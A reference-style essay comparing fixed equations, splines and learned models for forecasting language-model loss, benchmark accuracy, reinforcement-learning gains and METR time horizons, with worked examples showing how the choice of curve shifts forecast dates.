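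*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) comes nearest to testing a fractional polynomial on language-model loss. It uses a log-quadratic surface, which includes squared logarithms like a two-term fractional polynomial with the repeated power 0, but has two inputs. The researchers fitted it to the 221 original Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of larger models. The average error was 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for a trimmed power-law fit. The comparison left out one of the 24 larger runs, which had an unusually high loss.

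This is a success for a polynomial form, but only over a short distance. The largest Chinchilla runs had about 16 billion parameters, four times the size limit for models in the fit, and a large model trained on few tokens may use no more compute than the fitted runs. The quadratic in the numerical example turned upward only at nine times the largest run's compute, so a test over this range could miss the same problem.

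### Regression without an equation

Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the Chinchilla equation with a standard machine-learning method, since they see no strong theoretical reason for the equation. They tried a small neural network that predicts loss from N and D, and kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on runs with similar N and D. On 240 of the original Chinchilla runs, both methods had almost half the equation's average squared error on runs left out of the fit. On their own small transformers, the equation's squared error was 30 to 40 times as large as that of the other methods.

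The single data exponent may be part of the problem. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate saturating power law to the Chinchilla runs at each model size, the exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6. The Farseer law allows the exponent to vary with model size, and a neural network can learn such variation without an explicit equation.

However, the validation tested only interpolation. The researchers removed a random 20% of the runs, fitted the rest and repeated this 20 times, so most removed runs had neighbours on every side. They also used the network only within the measured range of model sizes and data. They took the lowest predicted loss at each compute budget and fitted a saturating power law to those values. Any forecast for a larger run would therefore still come from the fixed law.

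For the Chinchilla runs, this procedure gave a compute exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.18 from the Chinchilla equation. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the excess loss would shrink by a factor of 3.0 instead of 3.4. In almost all cases, the researchers had to trim the ends of the compute range by hand, partly because the network's predictions were less accurate there, which is a problem for forecasting because it depends most on the upper end.

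Outside the measured range, these methods give implausible forecasts. The kernel's measure of similarity falls to zero with distance, so the predicted loss of a very large model trained on a lot of data returns to the average of the observed losses. The neural network is built from smooth versions of ReLUs, which are almost straight far from zero. If its inputs are log N and log D, its forecast ends in a nearly straight line, like that of a linear spline. Unless that line is flat, the predicted loss will eventually become negative or rise.

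*Meta Models* (2026) tested regression on real extrapolation, using Delphi. It fitted several methods to the 81 smaller runs, all using at most 3×10^20 FLOPs, and predicted the loss of seven larger ones, three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The main method was TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables of data. In one version it predicted the loss directly. In another it predicted the error of a Chinchilla fit, and the researchers used that prediction to correct the fit. The errors below are in nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms.

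| Method | Average error on the seven larger runs |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla equation corrected by TabPFN | 0.009 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla equation alone | 0.149 |

TabPFN alone had about a third of the Chinchilla equation's error on runs with up to 333 times the largest compute used for fitting. This is the best result for a flexible method on a long extrapolation of language-model loss. But the Delphi team's scaling law was even more accurate, so the Chinchilla fit's large error does not show that fixed laws in general extrapolate poorly. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that equally good Chinchilla fits give very different forecasts on some ladders, including Delphi.

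Combining the Chinchilla equation with TabPFN worked best, even though the equation fit poorly by itself. The equation probably got the tail of the curve roughly right, which left a smaller and smoother error for TabPFN to predict. XGBoost did much worse, probably because decision trees predict a constant value beyond the range of their data and so cannot follow an error that keeps growing.

The evidence comes from only three compute levels, and the corrected forecast's error rose from about 0.005 at the two lower levels to 0.032 at 10^23 FLOPs. *Meta Models* also made its predictions after the results were public, whereas the Delphi team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance.

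## Benchmark accuracy: curves that no single equation fits

Loss is convenient to forecast, but most people want to know what a model will be able to do. Benchmarks measure this as accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is much harder to extrapolate than loss. Researchers have tried sigmoids, power laws, a spline and a neural network.

### Why accuracy behaves differently from loss

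Loss falls whenever a model gives slightly more probability to the right token, but accuracy rises only when an answer flips from wrong to right. On a test with four options per question, accuracy can stay near the guessing level of 25% while loss falls steadily. It may then rise quickly, and it must level off at 100%, or slightly lower if the answer key contains mistakes. On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow.

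The usual choice for such data is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the logarithm of compute, b is the guessing level, b + a is the ceiling, x₀ is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Unlike a polynomial or an ordinary spline, the curve levels off at the guessing level and the ceiling.

Scores from small models give very little information about the ceiling, however. Suitable midpoints can make two sigmoids nearly identical at low compute even if one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 50%. If both start at zero and have k = 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute, the first can give scores of 0.2, 1.1 and 4.7% at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest compute, and the second 0.2, 1.1 and 4.5%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the last score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is too large to distinguish the curves. At 100,000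 times the smallest compute, they predict 82% and 45%.

### From scale to task loss to accuracy

One way to get more information out of small models is to forecast accuracy in two steps. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first use the Chinchilla equation to predict task loss from model size and the amount of training data. Task loss is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers. They then convert task loss L into accuracy with the sigmoid above, replacing x with L and making the parameter a negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

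The ladder had 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The 7-billion-parameter target used roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the 13-billion-parameter target used roughly 200 times as much.

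They fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the ladder models saved during training) and an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. The added point fixes the upper tail by assumption, much as outside data anchored the survival curves.

| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model (percentage points) | Error for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
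| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The large errors on the two ARC tests came partly from the first step, which overestimated their task losses by 7 to 16%. The second step can magnify such errors. At its steepest point, the fitted HellaSwag sigmoid turns a 1% error in task loss into a 1.8-point error in accuracy, compared with about half a point for MMLU.

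Bhagia and colleagues suggest using noise to identify unreliable forecasts in advance. Across ten tasks, fluctuations in one ladder model's task loss correlated with the second step's error for the 7B model (correlation 0.82). The correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, an unusually noisy test that they left out of their main results.

The format of the questions also matters. The errors above are for a format in which the model's answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability. If the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick a letter, small models score at chance. During the training of the two large models, accuracy in this format stayed at chance, jumped and then rose steadily, a shape that a sigmoid could not fit. Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU in this format to within half a point only by fitting the sigmoid to the steady phase.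 This required data from the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run, so the forecast took substantial compute.

### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate loss. With Q for accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, their law is

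−log Q = A/C^α

This is a power law, but it gives an S-shaped curve for Q itself. If Q starts at 10% and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, accuracy rises to 32, 56, 75 and then 87%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although the law has only two constants.

They trained models with a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times as large. The law's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one break. Each form was more accurate on six benchmarks, but the broken power law's largest error was 8.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the other law. The broken power law's four extra constants gave it a closer average fit to the smaller runs but did not make its predictions more accurate overall.

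In a separate comparison, two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average and the direct power law by 1.5. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. But they fitted an equation with seven constants to only 16 finished models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs and extrapolated much less far. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so their law can be fitted only once some models have started to improve.

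### How many tasks scale predictably

Both teams worked mostly with benchmarks on which small models make visible progress. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at a wider set of 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

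The 39% is a rough figure because the tasks were sorted by how their curves looked, with no numerical threshold for a close fit. The sorting was also based on fit, not forecasting accuracy. The other 61% include tasks that some equations can fit. A sigmoid, for example, describes the breakthrough tasks better than a line does, although it is difficult to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve.

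The category can also change with the experimental setup. The CommonsenseQA curve changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in another group's models, which were tested on a version with a different number of options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's models because their losses covered too narrow a range. A more flexible curve would have fitted these artifacts of the setup along with any real effect of scale.

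The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion because it mainly predicted averages over tasks. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the RedPajama data set, the errors on individual tasks ranged from 5 to 26%, but the error on the average was 0.05%. Irregularities in different tasks partly cancel, so a fixed law may be adequate for a broad average, though it is less useful for forecasting one particular ability.

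### A neural network in place of the equation

Lourie, Hu and Cho also helped write *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which argues that no simple family of equations can cover all these shapes. It also argues that average loss hides useful information, since two models with the same average can differ in which tokens they predict well. As a replacement, the paper proposes NeuNeu, a 19.5-million-parameter network that learns from real training runs (see the section on Bayesian forecasts).

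It has three inputs:

- the accuracies measured so far in the run
- the amount of compute between measurements, in relative units so that runs of different sizes look alike
- the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of test text

Its 144 public training runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 data sets. With 66 tasks per run, they produced 9,504 accuracy curves. The researchers tested it on new random seeds, a new data set and other model families, each time giving it the first 20% of a run.

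Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, which fits a separate sigmoid from loss to accuracy for each task. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four of the benchmarks. LC-PFN is the prior-data fitted network for general learning curves described earlier with the Bayesian forecasts.

| Benchmark | Logistic law | Broken power law | LC-PFN | NeuNeu without token probabilities | NeuNeu |
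|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The comparison gave the methods different information. The two equations received the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, but no accuracies from the run they were predicting. NeuNeu had the first fifth of those accuracies. It kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic law when the researchers removed the token probabilities and left only the accuracies and compute. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having each run's starting accuracy, and a sigmoid shifted to match the early scores might have closed part of the gap. It probably would not have closed all of it, because LC-PFN also had the early scores and did only about as well as the logistic law overall. Training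 on real language-model runs seems to have helped NeuNeu too.

Some of the tests used models much larger than any in the training data, including a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes the transformer with an older architecture. The equations' errors on these models were about four times as large as on new seeds of models the training data contained, and NeuNeu was again the most accurate. Even in these tests, it extrapolated compute at most fivefold, so someone planning a large model would have to complete a fifth of the training before getting a forecast. The method is better suited to deciding which runs to continue. Given the first 20% of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one that would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

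NeuNeu's intervals were close to calibrated overall, as the earlier section reported, while the equations in this comparison gave no intervals at all.

### A spline and a sigmoid on the same scores

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares a spline with a fixed form on AI benchmark scores. Its data come from thousands of public models that developers had trained further after pretraining. To measure what is attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models with that compute fall below, rather than their average accuracy.

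The researchers fitted four kinds of curve to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. They did this for six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. The monotone spline includes the plain sigmoid as a special case. The table gives the average gap between the intended 98% and the actual share of models below the curve.

| Curve | Calibration error on the fitted period (percentage points) | On the next period |
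|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Monotone spline | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The spline's extra flexibility did not help on later models and did little harm. Both errors are large for a curve that should have only 2% of models above it. The result does not show which form extrapolates better, because the researchers deliberately tested only within the range of compute they had fitted.

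A larger problem was that the relationship between compute and accuracy changed over time. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% when the data began in 2022 to 94% when they ended in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods raised the scores that a model of the same size could reach, and no curve based on compute alone, however flexible, can represent that change.

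### Reinforcement learning

Some of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved, R, with a sigmoid in log compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain. The researchers found this form much more stable than a power law, and more stable still when they left out the earliest part of each run. Once C is far above C_mid, the remaining gap to A shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), as in a saturating power law.

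The ceiling is again the difficult constant to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a reliable estimate requires runs that continue until they level off. The researchers could fit the full sigmoid only to their 20-million-parameter models and used a straight line in log compute for the rest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a sigmoid-type law and a log-linear one to the first 200 training steps and extends them to step 350. Both fit the observed steps well. The straight line has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail, but a good fit to the early steps is no guide to when.

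### Better measurements or wider intervals

When small models score near zero, a more flexible curve has no trend to fit, and there is stronger evidence for changing the measurement. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) had trouble extrapolating an agent's average score per episode because it did not change smoothly with compute. The researchers replaced it with an Elo rating, as used in chess. The rating rose linearly with log compute, which allowed reliable extrapolation by a factor of up to 100.

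van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, keep the original benchmark as the target but also test the small models on easier versions. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, hide a share of the solution's words, or let a stronger model influence each token. With H for the amount of help, they fit

accuracy = max(F, b + a/(1 + e^(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))))

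where F is a flat floor and x is again log compute, or log model size for families of released models. Help shifts the curve sideways in the same way as extra scale, so a small model with hints stands in for a larger one without them. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real benchmark.

Across several model families and three difficult benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary sigmoid fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. On the Delphi ladder, van Adrichem and colleagues used models of up to 10^20 FLOPs to predict the 10^23-FLOP model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. The ordinary sigmoid's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when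 the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOPs.

The improvement came from extra data, because the curve was still essentially a sigmoid. The method needs worked solutions or a suitable stronger model, and on Delphi it also needed repeated training runs. When most compute levels had only one run, the average error over different sets of fitted models was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

Hints do not help with a task whose scores really do change direction, or one that depends on a training method nobody has invented yet. A forecaster needs wider intervals for these tasks, and past errors are a poor guide to how wide. Suppose every small model scores within a point of 25% on a four-option test. Forecasts of 25% would always have been nearly right, so a method that sets its intervals from earlier errors, like the conformal prediction that Bryant and Liu use for loss, would give its narrowest interval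 just before a breakthrough. The forecaster has to set the width using other tasks, by checking how often scores suddenly rose after being flat for as long.

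## METR's time horizons: four curves that fit the same past

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and task length has no upper limit. Forecasters extrapolate METR's results to predict when AI can do a month's or a century's work, and the predicted date depends heavily on which curve they fit.

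### From task results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

From January 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR pays experts to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of tasks it has no valid timing and relies on an expert's figure instead. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate p as a function of the human time t:

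p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Because success falls so gradually, the curve still predicts 40% success on 24-hour tasks.

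METR then plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, so the fitted trend in h is exponential. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

This trend is fitted to release dates and does not include compute. If training compute C grows fivefold a year, a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months is proportional to C^1.2, so the trend could reflect a power law in compute. But data, training methods and tools also improve over time. If spending on compute slowed, a curve fitted to dates would miss the change, which a curve fitted to compute might capture.

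### Other curves for the success rate

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depend on the logistic curve. It fitted a monotone spline with 15 knots, a local regression, a rolling average and several other S-shaped curves to the same success rates. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the methods gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's published figure. Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of method because its horizon was closest to the end of the task suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

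Some of the sensitivity comes from very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost always succeed on tasks of a few seconds, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

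A programming choice had the same effect. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep slopes, much as a penalised spline limits wiggles. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR found that pulling each model's slope towards the average for all models, instead of towards zero, did improve predictions, and that a stronger pull worked better. At the extreme, every model has the same slope, and this shared-slope logistic curve had the lowest cross-validated error of any method when METR left out whole families of similar tasks. It put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over eight hours.

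METR had explained in January why it did not use a monotone spline, although it thought one would be better in principle. The suite had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra constants, and the analysis already required about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for error bars.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fits one spline to all 26 models together to work around the shortage of tasks. This monotone spline, with four interior knots, converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and only the level of ability varies between models. On held-out task families, the shared spline scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of the paper's measures. METR's separate splines had not scored better, probably because the shape of each was estimated from a single model's results.

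The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The spline improved accuracy most for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons lay in or near this range. For the strongest models, the spline and the logistic curves are nearly the same.

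A spline succeeds on AI data here, but only within the range of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the suite, and a straight line would not show this change.

For long forecasts, the success curve matters less than these differences suggest. If horizons double every 4.3 months, multiplying every model's horizon by 1.5 would make the trend reach any future threshold only two and a half months earlier. An error that affects only the newest models distorts the forecast more because it also changes the trend's slope.

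### Four trends with nearly equal scores

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared several shapes for the trend. The analysis uses item response theory, a statistical method behind many educational tests, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. In the model, a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, with random variation between tasks of the same length. If ability rises linearly over time, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially.

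Moss fitted four trends in ability to METR's data up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025:

- a linear trend, with two constants
- a quadratic trend, with three, in which growth speeds up
- a power-law trend, also with three, in which ability depends on elapsed time raised to an estimated power
- a saturating trend, with four, in which ability approaches a ceiling

The power law here is a function of time, unlike the power laws in compute elsewhere in this reference. It has the form of a one-term fractional polynomial with a freely fitted power, and the quadratic is a two-term fractional polynomial with powers 1 and 2. The comparison is therefore close to a direct test of fractional polynomials on AI data.

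All four trends fitted the data about equally well. Their predictive scores, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time, differed by at most about six points over thousands of attempts. But their forecasts were years apart. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, associates the 125-year threshold with AI that can automate coding.

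| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The nearly equal scores are weak evidence about the trend's shape, because Moss allows each model to be better or worse than the trend for its date. A model's results on other tasks therefore largely determine its predicted success on a held-out task, and the shape of the trend hardly affects that prediction. Leaving out the newest models and predicting their ability would test the shapes more directly, although a few models with wide error bars might not be enough to distinguish the shapes either.

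Moss also tried a trend in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely moved the estimated date from the prior, so the forecast almost entirely reflected that prior.

The 80% horizon also depends on how the estimate treats differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In Moss's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Under the linear trend, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty, but not until October 2030 for tasks picked at random. Moss first thought METR's published figures were for tasks of average difficulty and so about ten times too high. METR researchers replied that their method is closer to picking tasks at random, and Moss accepted that the description had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian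 model that gave leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the size and even the direction of any correction are unclear.

### What the intervals leave out

Each interval in the table is calculated on the assumption that its trend has the right shape. The linear interval for a 125-year horizon is 28 months wide because the slope and the current level are uncertain, but it doesn't account for possible acceleration. The mean date under the quadratic trend is a year and a half before the start of that interval.

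The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because Moss treats the human task times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that includes the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

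These errors still affect the forecast less than the choice of trend does. Going from a horizon of about four hours to 125 years takes 18 doublings, or about 78 months at 4.3 months each. A 10% error in the doubling time therefore moves the date when the horizon reaches 125 years by about eight months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level moves it by about five months. Switching from the linear trend to the quadratic moves it by 31 months.

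Averaging over the trends brings this disagreement into the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the linear and quadratic trends equal weight and ignores the other two. The mean date for a 125-year horizon is then

0.5 × (July 2032) + 0.5 × (December 2029) ≈ the end of March 2031

The 95% interval runs from about September 2028 to about August 2033. This span of nearly five years is wider than either trend's own interval. The mean date is a poor summary because it lies between two peaks and outside the linear trend's interval.

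The effect of the weights is clearer in the probabilities. The chance of reaching 125 years by the end of 2030 is about 85% under the quadratic trend and less than 1% under the linear one. It is a little over 40% if the two are weighted equally, and about 20% if the quadratic gets a quarter of the weight. The data do little to determine these weights, so the answer depends largely on the forecaster's prior. Giving the saturating trend some weight would add a substantial chance that AI never reaches 125 years.

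### A kink and where to put the knot

METR's data have a visible kink. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Moss found that a single smooth trend fit the kink poorly when the older models were included. A line with a breakpoint around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, looked better by eye, but Moss did not fit one because the computation took too long.

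Such a line is a linear spline with one knot:

log h = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·(t − τ)₊

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the kink. The forecast continues at the later slope, b₁ + b₂.

Suppose the horizon grows threefold a year for five years and then tenfold a year for two, and developers release models at even intervals. A single straight line fitted to all seven years grows only 3.8-fold a year, and by the end of the seventh year the true horizon is already 3.4 times the line's value. If tenfold growth continues for another year, the true horizon will be 9 times the line's value, while a spline with a knot at the bend will predict it exactly.

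A quadratic fitted to the same models extends the one bend into permanent acceleration, so a single change of pace can look like superexponential growth. The quadratic's forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, about right after three, and too high by a factor of 3.6 after five.

If the faster pace was temporary and growth returns to threefold a year immediately after the last model, the spline's forecast will be 3.3 times too high after one year and 11 times too high after two. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers could not keep increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

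Forecasters often make the same choice when they decide which models to include, without mentioning a knot. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023. The later start discards the old slope much as a knot at 2023 would. The paper also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, because METR considers those estimates too uncertain. The rule is understandable, but removing points because they are high tends to flatten the end of the trend, where a forecaster would look for acceleration.

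There may be a more recent kink as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast capabilities there are advancing. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the pace since October 2025 has been about twice that of the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so it does not translate directly into time horizons. But the width of the interval illustrates how uncertain a slope is when it is estimated from a year of models. Because growth is exponential, forecasts two years ahead would differ greatly between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

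### The trends against later models

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of its being between about 15 and 40. The long-run trend alone implied slightly under 20 hours. The first new result came in February, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66.

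By May the task suite could no longer measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

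Moss published crossing dates instead of yearly forecasts, but the dates imply approximate horizons for the months in between. They fit a calendar month of about 730 hours better than METR's working month of 167 hours. The table therefore uses 730 hours and, for the two curved trends, an assumed horizon of four to six hours in December 2025.

| Trend | February 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
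|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 hours | 21 hours | 150 hours |
| Power-law | 6–8 hours | 35–42 hours | 470 hours |
| Quadratic | 6–8 hours | 40–47 hours | 730 hours |
| Reported for a leading model | 12 hours | About 40 hours | – |

The November result is close to the values from both accelerating trends and almost twice the value from the linear one. The reported doubling time is also shorter than the linear trend's 4.3 months and just below its 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

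Opus 4.6's position above the linear trend should not count for much yet. METR's error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction, and the best model at any given time tends to lie above a trend fitted to all models. Several reasonable adjustments would also bring Opus 4.6 closer to the linear trend. For example, using only METR's private tasks lowers its horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

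The new tasks weaken the comparison further. When METR moved to its 228-task suite in January, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) attributed the changes in the models' horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise. A similar shift in November could explain much of the gap between 21 and 40 hours. Comparing old and new models on the same tasks would remove this problem.

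By a rough calculation, a result of 40 hours should move the weights only a little. If all these sources of error together have a standard deviation of a factor of two, that result is about 1.5 times as likely under the quadratic trend as under the linear one. Equal weights would then become roughly 60 to 40 in favor of the quadratic trend, and the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 would rise from a little over 40% to about 50%.

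Measurements from the next year should better distinguish the linear trend from the quadratic one, provided METR's tasks are long enough to measure horizons of several hundred hours. By November 2027 the two trends differ by a factor of five, which is more than METR's usual error bars.

Forecasts of an early plateau have done worst. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's data with S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and predicted in February that capabilities would soon level off. Its curve fitted the existing horizons more closely than METR's exponential, though with more constants. Nine months later, horizons were still growing exponentially. METR had warned against such fits because, as with benchmark sigmoids, early data barely constrain the ceiling. Moss's saturating trend is harder to judge because its ceiling usually lies below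 730 hours, and a 40-hour horizon does not rule that out.

The result may also depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models work that requires judgement, including designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The exponential trend describes tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a forecaster who extends it to research or management needs evidence that ability there follows the same curve.
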